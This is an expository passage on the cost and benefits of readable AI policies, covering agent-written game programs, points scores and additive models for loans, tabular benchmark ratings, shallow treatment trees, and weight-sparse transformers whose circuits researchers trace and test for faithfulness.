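Cooperative games give clearer evidence of a loss. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write policies for Hanabi, a card game in which players give hints and see each other's cards but not their own. When each policy played with a copy of itself, the best network method averaged 24.5 points out of 25, and the best programs averaged 21.9. Random play should score close to zero because losing all lives counts as zero, so the programs lost about 11% of the network's advantage over random play. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that updates its estimates from a long history of hints, whereas a network can learn to do so over billions of steps.

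The programs were much better than networks at cooperating with unfamiliar partners in a kitchen game called Overcooked V2. In one layout, networks scored 194 with copies of themselves but −30 with networks from other training runs, because each run had developed its own conventions. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs scored 218 together. The agents had instructions to write policies that would work with unknown partners, which ordinary training with copies does not aim for. But the programs also beat several network methods designed for this purpose.

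### A rule for Google's data centres

Google's Borg software decides which machine in a data centre runs each job. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for scoring how well a job fits a machine. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the rule as a simple function that reclaimed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The gain is relative to Google's earlier scheduling, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using code instead of a neural network.

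Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025, preferred its code to deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. For a system that runs all day across a company's data centres, the savings in labour could justify choosing code even if it performed slightly worse.

### How much code a person can check

Some of these programs are easy to audit. The Pong policy has fewer than 30 lines, and without its checks for missing objects it amounts to this:

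```
target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above the target: move down
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below the target: move up
otherwise: stay
```

A reader can see how the program works and what it leaves out. For example, it doesn't account for bounces off the top and bottom walls, so it can aim at a point outside the playing field. Guo and colleagues' 59-line LunarLander program is still manageable to read, with separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes.

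The Minesweeper program that Lou and colleagues print is more than 200 lines long, not counting its helper functions. It looks for squares that must be safe and, if there are none, estimates the risk of each square. A patient reader can follow the program and will find that it assumes the board has ten mines, which could cause errors on boards with a different number.

The best rock-paper-scissors program from Hennes and colleagues has about 340 lines. It runs 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next move and gives each a vote equal to the fifth power of its recent score, so doubling a method's score multiplies its vote by 32. Every line is ordinary Python with helpful names and comments, but to work out a single move by hand, a reader would need the full match history and the current scores of all 32 methods.

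The program also contains a fault. One of its methods, which Hennes and colleagues call its most advanced component, checks which of five other methods is predicting the opponent best. It then assumes that the opponent is using the same method in return. One of the five keeps a table of how the program responds to each of the opponent's moves, but the advanced method looks up the entries under the wrong name:

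```
stored under:     'ROCK'
looked up under:  ('ROCK',)
```

Python treats these as different names, so the lookup finds nothing, and the advanced method makes no prediction whenever it needs that table. No error appears, because the other 31 methods still vote. Each line looks correct on its own, and the two are about 150 lines apart.

Comments can be wrong too. According to a comment in the poker program that Hennes and colleagues print, the function for starting a new game adapts a setting called "bravery", but the function only records which player is which.

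Weng calls the underlying difficulty "coupling complexity", meaning the number of connected states, rules, tests and past constraints that someone has to consider at once when changing a program. A program's length is a poor guide to its coupling complexity. In Weng's example, a 500-line program with clearly separated parts may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line program in which every line affects every other could be "a time bomb".

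The final Breakout program shows how such connections build up. The command that runs it sets 14 numbers, one of which makes the program aim up to 12 pixels off-centre when it is stuck. Once the first wall of bricks is gone, at a score of 432, another rule shrinks this offset as the ball approaches from eight steps away, so that 12 pixels become 6 at four steps. Anyone who wants to change the 12 has to check how the program plays both before and after the score reaches 432.

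Weng expects stronger coding agents to maintain more complexity, but the amount that a person can check doesn't grow with the model. Chirra and colleagues' measurements suggest that this gap is already widening. They averaged the size of the programs from seven models over 11 versions of their games. Their complexity measure counts the separate routes through a program's decisions and the places where it selects between two values. The last column ranks the models by how well programs from separate runs cooperated, with 1 as the best possible rank.

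| Model | Lines of code | Complexity | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 133 | 51 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 | 52 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 96 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 265 | 118 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 298 | 96 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 182 | 135 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 316 | 160 | 1.7 |

The two models that wrote the best programs also wrote the most complex ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs were fairly short but had more decisions in each line. Complexity scores understate the work of an auditor who must rule out a dangerous action in every state. A program that makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row has a complexity of only 21, but up to 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers. Chirra and colleagues report using GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the policies, perhaps for convenience. An auditor who did the same would be relying on one model's explanation of another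 model's code.

Planning also makes a program's behavior harder to predict from its code, a difficulty that line counts don't measure. A reader of Weng's Ant program can understand the rhythm of the legs and how the program scores a plan, but can't work out from the code alone what the robot will do next, because that depends on the results of hundreds of simulated steps.

Engineers can limit a program's complexity by making simplicity part of the search. In the Atari experiments, Weng told the agent to simplify the code after every new best score and to keep the simpler version only if it scored as well. A stricter approach would be to set a maximum program size, as researchers do with trees. Guo and colleagues do not balance performance against interpretability in their search, but leave that to future work.

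## Sparse scores, rule lists and additive models for decisions about people

Many decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, take a single step, so the policy needs no plan or memory. The inputs are usually facts with plain names, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. Very short policies are most likely to perform well on decisions like these, and for some types of policy, a program can prove that it has found the best one of a given size.

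### A points score for loans

Suppose a lender has records of 200 past loans and considers three warning signs. The applicant may have missed a payment in the past year, may have debts above half a year's income, or may have started a new job within the past year. In this made-up example, the records look like this:

| Warning signs | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 4 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 8 |
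| High debts | 30 | 9 |
| New job | 30 | 6 |
| Missed payment and high debts | 12 | 9 |
| Missed payment and new job | 8 | 5 |
| High debts and new job | 14 | 8 |
| All three | 6 | 5 |

A lender who granted every loan would have been wrong 54 times, or 27% of the time. To fit a score, a program chooses which signs earn points, how many points each earns, and the total at which the lender refuses. It looks for the lowest value of

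share of wrong decisions + λ × number of items in the score

where λ is the accuracy the lender would give up to make the score one item shorter. These are the best scores of each length:

| Score | Wrong decisions | Value if λ = 0.01 | Value if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No items, grant every loan | 27% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Refuse after a missed payment | 23% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Refuse if missed payment and high debts | 22% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
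| One point per sign, refuse at two points | 20% | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The program keeps all three items when λ is 0.01 but only the missed payment when λ is 0.02. The three-item score has no representation gap. In each of the eight groups, it chooses whichever decision was right more often, so a neural network with the same three inputs couldn't make fewer mistakes on these records.

Scores can also estimate risks. Here 5% of applicants with no points defaulted, 29% of those with one point, 65% with two and 83% with three. The recidivism score in Rudin's paper converts points into risk with the formula

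risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

so one point means a risk of 50%.

Whole-number points are easy to add up but hard to fit. One method is to fit ordinary weights and round them, but three useful items with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero. A program that searches the whole numbers directly avoids this problem. But ten possible items with between −5 and 5 points each give about 26 billion combinations, so the program must rule out most of them without trying them.

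### Rule lists and sparse trees

A rule list can make the same decisions as the three-item score:

```
if missed payment and high debts:   refuse
else if missed payment and new job: refuse
else if high debts and new job:     refuse
else:                               grant
```

A rule list needs three rules to express "at least two of the three signs", so a score suits that condition better. A rule list is more natural when one fact decides the outcome regardless of the others.

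Programs that find optimal rule lists add a penalty for each rule to the error rate and build lists from the top. Suppose the program has found a list that is wrong 23% of the time. A new list that begins by refusing everyone without a missed payment turns away 127 people who repaid, or 63.5% of all applicants. No later rule can undo those mistakes, so the program discards every list that starts this way. Once it has tried or discarded every list, it has proved that the best list it found is optimal for the training records, though another list may do better on new applicants.

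An algorithm of this kind produced the rule list for Florida arrests, which uses age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of each type of error on data from Broward County. This shows that three rules can replace COMPAS, but other opaque models may be more accurate than COMPAS.

The same method works for trees, with a penalty for each leaf. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, such optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees, were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

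### Additive models

A points score gives everyone with high debts the same number of points. An additive model replaces the points with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly at first and then steeply as debts grow:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms f(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here b is a starting value, each f₁, f₂ and so on is the curve for one input, and the last terms cover pairs of inputs that matter together. To follow one decision, a reader looks up a value on each curve and adds them. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. On the loan records it would work roughly like this:

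1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, the average default rate of 27%.
2. Take one input, and fit a tiny tree to the errors that remain. The 46 applicants with a missed payment defaulted 59% of the time, 32 points above the prediction. The other 154 defaulted 18% of the time, about 9 points below it.
3. Correct a small part of the error. With a step of one tenth, the prediction rises by 3.2 points for the first group and falls by 0.9 for the second.
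4. Do the same with the next input, and keep cycling through the inputs, often thousands of times.
5. Add up all the trees that used the same input. Their sum is that input's curve.
6. Look for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the curves miss, and add a small grid of values for each of the strongest pairs.

For yes-or-no outcomes, real programs apply the corrections to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The small steps matter because inputs are correlated. People with high debts also tend to miss payments, and if the first input could correct the whole error at once, its estimated effect would include effects that belong to the second.

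*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) compared ways of fitting the curves and found that a method based on many small trees, which produces stepped curves, consistently beat earlier ones. *GAMI-Net* (2020) uses small neural networks, which produce smooth curves. GAMI-Net and EBM predicted about equally well on 20 datasets with numerical outcomes. Smooth curves should do better when the real effect is smooth, and stepped curves when it jumps, for example at a legal age limit.

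### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's argument that readability need not cost accuracy doesn't assume that the world is simple. It starts from the observation that a dataset often allows many different models to predict about equally well. These models form the Rashomon set, which gets its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Formally, it contains every model f with

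L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

where L is the error on the training data and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. In the loan example, with ε at three percentage points, the scores with one, two and three items all belong to the set.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sketches why a large Rashomon set, whose models are all accurate, should contain a simple model. It represents each possible model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. If every point is within a distance d of a simple model, then any ball of radius d contains a simple model. A Rashomon set large enough to contain such a ball must then contain a model that is both simple and accurate.

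Noise enlarges the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, because a model loses little accuracy by disagreeing with the best one about cases that are hard to predict. Suppose a simple model disagrees with the best one about 5% of applicants. If the inputs fully determined who repays, and the best model were always right, the simple model would lose five percentage points of accuracy. But if each of those applicants has only a 55% chance of doing what the best model predicts, the best model is correct for an average of 55% of them and the simple model for 45%. The simple model then loses 5% × (0.55 − 0.45), or half a percentage point.

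*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds a second mechanism, which depends on the choices of the people who build models. Noise makes outcomes vary more, so complicated models do worse on new data than in training. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share, called the Rashomon ratio, perform nearly as well as the best one. The paper also proves a direct link for ridge regression, a method that fits weighted sums and penalises large weights. Adding noise to the inputs has the same effect as strengthening the penalty, and it raises the ratio.

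Recidivism and credit fit this description well. Whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on later job offers and on where the police patrol, and whether a borrower repays depends on illnesses and layoffs that no application form can record. An analyst can also look for signs of a large Rashomon set by training several kinds of model and comparing their performance. Random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform similarly on the same data despite working differently, which leads Rudin to suspect that large Rashomon sets are common. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) also links similar performance across methods to large Rashomon sets, but as a hypothesis.

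A large set also lets the owner choose which model to use. Two models that each judge 70% of people correctly can disagree on up to 60% of them, if the models make their mistakes on different people. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests searching the set for the fairest model. An auditor could then check a company's claim that no fairer model is as accurate as its own.

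### When the argument fails

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. A simulated robot moves according to fixed equations, so Rudin's argument gives much less reason to expect a short policy to control it well. The amount of noise also depends on which inputs the model has. If a lender starts to collect applicants' bank transactions, some defaults that looked random become predictable, and a simple model that was close to the best may no longer be.

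It also fails when the simple form can't closely approximate the complicated one. Suppose an outcome depends on whether two yes-or-no facts match. An additive model with one term per fact can do no better than guessing, however large the Rashomon set of neural networks is. Adding a term for the pair solves this case, but the model could fail again on a pattern that involves three facts at once. Photographs present the same difficulty, because a single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours.

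The argument addresses the representation gap but not the search gap, because even when a good simple model exists, somebody has to find it. That model may also be worse than the best one by as much as ε. If ε is two points, whether a two-point loss is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* describes a pattern that could help an engineer choose a model size. As a family of models grows, its best accuracy rises and then levels off. Growing the family further adds little accuracy and lowers the share of good models, so the point where accuracy levels off is a sensible place to stop.

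### What the comparisons found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine-learning methods across 20 datasets and 68,500 training runs, with an extensive search for good settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for data in tables. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an earlier study by several of the same researchers reached the same conclusion with five additive models and six standard ones. Without a strict trade-off, the more opaque model doesn't always perform better, but it could still do so on average.

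In an earlier comparison on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the performance lost by using a readable model varied widely. The readable models were decision trees, rule sets and weighted sums with at most seven parts. The opaque ones were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and very large versions of the readable forms. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of the 90 datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but the opaque model was far ahead on a few and the readable model was far ahead on a few others. The gap tended to be smaller on datasets with more irrelevant information, which fits the argument about noise, and larger where no straight boundary separates the two outcomes.

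That comparison has biases in both directions. The winner on each side was the model with the best score on the test data, which favours the side with more candidates, in this case the opaque one. Including additive models might also have reduced the loss. On the other hand, the comparison left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest of the older opaque methods. They add up hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

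*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares a larger set of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but includes no opaque ones, so it can't measure the performance cost of readability. It does show how much performance varies among readable methods. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain weighted sums were among the weakest. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability formula) was clearly behind, and the rest were hard to separate. A bank choosing between a small tree and a weighted sum therefore can't rely on a general ranking and has to try both.

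The study calls the extra training time an "interpretability tax". Optimal trees and the more flexible additive models took ten to a hundred times as long to train as simpler methods. But each final model was trained for at most 300 seconds on one processor core, so the extra time hardly matters for a lender that retrains its model once a month.

Tuning can reverse such results. An earlier paper reported that IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, could beat EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found EBM stronger and attributed the difference to the earlier paper's setup, which did not let EBM use pairs of inputs.

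### The comparator has improved

Most claims that readable models perform about as well as opaque ones rest on comparisons with boosted trees or older neural networks. Tabular foundation models have since overtaken both. Developers train such a network once, often on millions of artificial tables. For a new task, the network takes past records and their outcomes as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. TabPFN was the first well-known example.

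Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuously updated benchmark that now ranks these models. They examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, mostly because the others were duplicates, weren't real prediction tasks or had other flaws. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. If one method's rating is D points above another's, its expected chance of doing better on a dataset is

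1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven. Elo shows how often a method wins but not by how much. For the size of the difference, the benchmark uses improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given method's, averaged over datasets.

The table shows ratings from October 2026. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists them in full. XGBoost is a standard program for boosted trees, and the last three rows are foundation models. Improvability is in brackets.

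| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 with categories as outcomes | 13 with numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 988 (34%) | 1,070 (32%) | 435 (39%) |
| EBM | 1,254 (21%) | 1,302 (22%) | 1,150 (16%) |
| XGBoost | 1,359 (18%) | 1,365 (20%) | 1,444 (11%) |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 (8%) | 1,845 (9%) | 2,144 (3%) |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 (3%) | 1,929 (4%) | 2,269 (1%) |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 (4%) | 1,920 (6%) | 2,395 (1%) |

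EBM performs nearly as well as XGBoost when the outcome is a category, as it is in most decisions about people. Its rating is 63 points lower, which gives it a 41% chance of beating XGBoost on any one dataset. That chance falls to 16% when the outcome is a number. EBM's chance of beating LimiX-2 is below 3% even for categories. The claim that readable models keep up was therefore roughly true when the comparison was with boosted trees predicting categories, but it doesn't hold against the newest models.

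The loss can still be modest in absolute terms. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures how often a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. If the best model gets this right 92% of the time and EBM 90%, their errors are 8% and 10%, and EBM's improvability is 20%, which is close to its actual average. On some datasets the difference will be much larger or smaller.

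Even these ratings slightly overstate EBM's performance as a readable model, because they come from averaging the predictions of EBMs with different settings. If the engineer has to choose one setting, the overall rating drops from 1,254 to 1,220. The models EBM is compared with also keep improving. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported a newer version of LimiX-2 in first place among 109 entries, 27 points ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

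This progress also weakens Rudin's argument. Her Rashomon set contains the models whose accuracy is within ε of the best model's, and she suggests using boosted trees as that benchmark. When a better model appears and ε stays the same, some readable models drop out of the set. Her evidence that many methods tie is weaker too, since a few methods now win consistently on these datasets.

The new models may win because they learn more from few records, having been trained on many artificial tables, rather than because they use complicated rules. In that case, part of EBM's deficit is search gap, and a readable model trained to copy a foundation model could recover some of that deficit. In the comparison of 90 datasets, small models trained to copy the best opaque model did slightly better on average than small models trained directly on the data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized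 Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) applies a related idea to additive models, using a foundation model to choose which combinations of inputs to include.

TabArena also tests each method on records drawn at random from the same data as the training records, but a lender's next applicants may differ from past ones. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes tests on later periods and on unseen groups. Cheng and colleagues report ratings that give XGBoost a 14% chance of beating the leader on BeyondArena, compared with 3% on TabArena. The ratings don't include EBM, so it is unclear whether readable models also catch up under these conditions.

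A foundation model would be harder to audit than an ordinary network. TabAbax, a fairly small foundation model, has about 29 million parameters. Because it takes the past records as input, its decision about one applicant also depends on all those other records.

### From accuracy to money

F1 scores and Elo ratings don't measure how much money readability costs a lender. Suppose that in the loan example each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $300. A loan is then worth granting only if the risk of default is below 25%.

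| Policy | Wrong decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every loan | 54 | −$1,600 |
| Three signs, refuse at two points | 40 | $5,200 |
| Three signs, refuse at one point | 74 | $6,400 |
| Missed payment or high debts, refuse at one point | 56 | $7,000 |

The most profitable score earns $7,000, which is the most any policy with these three inputs, readable or not, can earn on these records. Readability therefore costs nothing here. The most accurate score is longer and earns $1,800 less, so fitting the score to accuracy instead of profit loses about a quarter of the possible earnings. The most profitable score makes more mistakes than granting every loan would, but its mistakes lose less money.

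How much performance the lender loses also depends on how it uses the score. Applicants with only one warning sign defaulted 40% of the time if the sign was a missed payment, 30% if it was high debts and 20% if it was a new job. The three-item score gives all of them one point and the same estimated risk, their average of 29%. If the lender uses this average to set each borrower's interest rate, it will overcharge some people and undercharge others. An additive model, or a score with different points for each sign, would reduce these errors.

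A lender can make the same calculation with its own figures. If it handles a million applications a year and a readable model earns 50 cents less on each, readability costs $500,000 a year. It can then compare that sum with what it spends on reviewing, defending and repairing an opaque model.

### Choosing treatments with a shallow tree

The loan records have a gap that the calculation ignored, since a real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Medical records have the same gap. They show how a patient fared on the treatment received, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. A policy for assigning treatments therefore has to rely on estimates, and statisticians often restrict it to a shallow tree. A common method has three steps:

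1. Train models, which may be opaque, to estimate each patient's outcome under each treatment.
2. Correct the estimates with what actually happened. If m is the estimate for the treatment the patient received, p the probability of receiving it and y the real outcome, the corrected value is m + (y − m)/p. Leave the estimates for the other treatments unchanged.
3. Try every tree up to a fixed depth, and keep the one whose assignments have the highest total value.

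Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of recovery for a patient with a drug and 50% without it. A coin toss assigns the patient the drug, and the patient recovers. The value of the drug is then 0.6 + (1 − 0.6)/0.5, or 1.4, and the value of no drug stays at 0.5. A probability can't be 1.4, but the correction is negative for patients who take the drug and don't recover. In a randomised trial, where p is known, these errors cancel on average even if the models in step 1 are poor.

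Shallow trees make the third step practical. With ten inputs and ten possible thresholds for each, there are 100 possible questions. A tree with two levels has three questions, so there are a million combinations. A tree with three levels has seven questions and 100 trillion combinations, although clever algorithms can skip most of them. Having fewer trees to choose from also helps because the corrected values are very noisy, and the more trees a program tries, the more likely it is to find one that looks good by chance.

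The performance cost can be stated in patients. Suppose a drug changes the chance of recovery by these amounts, in percentage points, and the four groups are equally large:

| Age | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | +2 | +10 |
| 65 or over | −6 | +4 |

Treating everyone raises the recovery rate by 2.5 points. The best tree with one question treats only the severely ill and raises it by 3.5. A tree with two levels can treat everyone except older patients with mild illness and raise it by 4. The one-question tree produces five fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients than the two-level tree. Deciding each patient's treatment by coin toss would raise the rate by 1.25 points, so the normalised cost of stopping at one question is 0.5/(4 − 1.25), or 0.18.

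An auditor can see at once from either tree who will get the drug. To judge whether a different tree would help more patients, the auditor also has to check the estimates, which may come from opaque models.

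## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. None of the forms covered so far can replace it. A single token means little without its neighbours, and even a small model that reads 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 can receive 2,048²⁵⁶ different texts, a number with 848 digits. A short tree could handle one pattern, such as closing a bracket, but a tree or score that continued any text sensibly would have to cover too many words and facts for anyone to read.

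Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable by training small language models in which almost every weight is zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Nearly all language models are transformers. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called channels, and passes it through a series of layers. Attention heads in these layers copy information from earlier tokens. Neurons read some channels at the current token, combine them and write the result back.

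In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every channel. With 2,048 channels, each neuron therefore has 4,096 connections. Eight layers of 8,192 neurons each would have about 268 million such connections, not counting the attention heads.

Single neurons also seem to serve several unrelated functions. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Gao and colleagues reasoned that giving each neuron only a few connections would limit this spreading, so training should push the network to represent each concept separately.

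### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The training method adds one step to the usual procedure:

1. Show the network some Python code, and adjust every weight slightly to improve its predictions.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights, whether positive or negative, and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights as training goes on, until the network reaches its target about halfway through.
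4. Continue training at that level.

Suppose a matrix holds the weights 0.90, −0.70, 0.40, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.02, and only two may stay nonzero. After step 2, it holds 0.90, −0.70 and four zeros. The next update still adjusts all six weights, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the two that were kept.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations (the values that neurons and other parts produce) be nonzero at any moment. They left one component dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table is large but easy to understand, and without it the few nonzero weights elsewhere would have to store the same information.

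### Finding the smallest circuit

A network whose weights are 99.9% zeros can still have millions of connections, so the team looked for circuits, the parts of the network that each perform one behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, it has to decide whether a variable is a set, which takes `.add`, or a string, which takes `+=`.

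For each task, a program gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes a channel. The program freezes each switched-off node at its average value over ordinary code, then searches for the switch settings that minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. The team usually accepted a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of 86%.

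Gao and colleagues measured the size of a circuit by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the team switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit they studied by hand decides how to close a string. If the code opened it with `("`, the model should close it with `")`, and if the code opened it with `('`, with `')`. The circuit works like this:

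1. An early neuron is positive on both opening tokens, so it marks where the string began.
2. A second early neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type of quote.
3. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for the token that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from it.
4. A positive value makes the model predict `")`, and a negative value makes it predict `')`.

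The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it performs the task almost perfectly. A reader could replace it with a rule:

```
find the token that opened the string
if it was (":  close with ")
else:          close with ')
```

But the rule describes only what these parts do on this task. The two neurons and the attention head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

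### A failure predicted from the circuit

A second circuit closes a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. It first marks every opening bracket. One attention head then averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If it is, the model predicts two closing brackets.

An average is a poor way to count. The numbers in the table are made up. Each opening bracket has a mark of 1, and the threshold is 0.15.

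| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so reading the sparse network revealed a weakness that ordinary networks share.

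This circuit was harder to read than the first. Gao and colleagues removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two values to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They chose three circuits because these looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

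### Circuits that the network doesn't use

Pruning can also produce a neat circuit that misdescribes the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and again found smaller circuits in the sparse ones, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. One task was to continue a phrase like "when Rita left" with "she" or "he". Drori then replaced it with a nonsense version, where the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The network had no reason to learn this, but pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real task.

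In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On such sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that does this, and it fails completely when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut.

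Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' averages did but may also have made them less faithful. The criticism concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse networks are easier to understand, but it makes the 16-fold difference weaker evidence of readability than the bracket failures, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in a network with nothing switched off. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of this kind of research.

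### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to test a sparse network is to skip the circuits and ask what each weight is for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this:

1. Set one weight to zero, and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model to write short Python functions that pick out such places, such as "the token is a verb of speaking".
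3. Put the weight back only where a function applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Put it back only where the function doesn't apply, and measure again.
5. Keep the best function, and test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only on the tokens the function selects leaves the loss 0.0002 above its original value, so those tokens account for 80% of the increase. Restoring it only on the other tokens leaves the loss 0.0009 above the original, so they account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so the function scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. Functions that apply to more than half of all tokens are excluded, because a function that applied to every token would otherwise score 100%.

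The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The first model comes from Gao and colleagues, and the next two are a matching pair from Drori. In the last column, the average score over ten new texts had to pass reliably.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
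| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The middle pair is the fairest comparison because the two models have the same design and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model had no reliable description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

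### A hundred to a thousand times the computing power

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a developer who could train a dense model for $10 million would pay between $1 billion and $10 billion to train a sparse one, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

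Much of the extra computation comes from multiplying by zero. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, so a standard program processes the zeros too. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and each nonzero weight does about as much as a weight in a dense network, the computer does 1,000 multiplications for every useful one.

Skipping the zeros saves less time than one might expect. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion otherwise. Skipping the zeros is still faster when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, at least for running the network. Training is harder to speed up because the program must calculate an adjustment for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which zeros should become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods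 to narrow the gap. They also argue that no chip could eliminate it, because the wiring for scattered connections takes up space that a dense design uses for arithmetic.

Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller and easier to read, because training had more possible connections to choose from. But a wider network also has more zeros to multiply, so it takes more computing power. At a fixed width, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Training on more text generally improved the predictions and enlarged the circuits.

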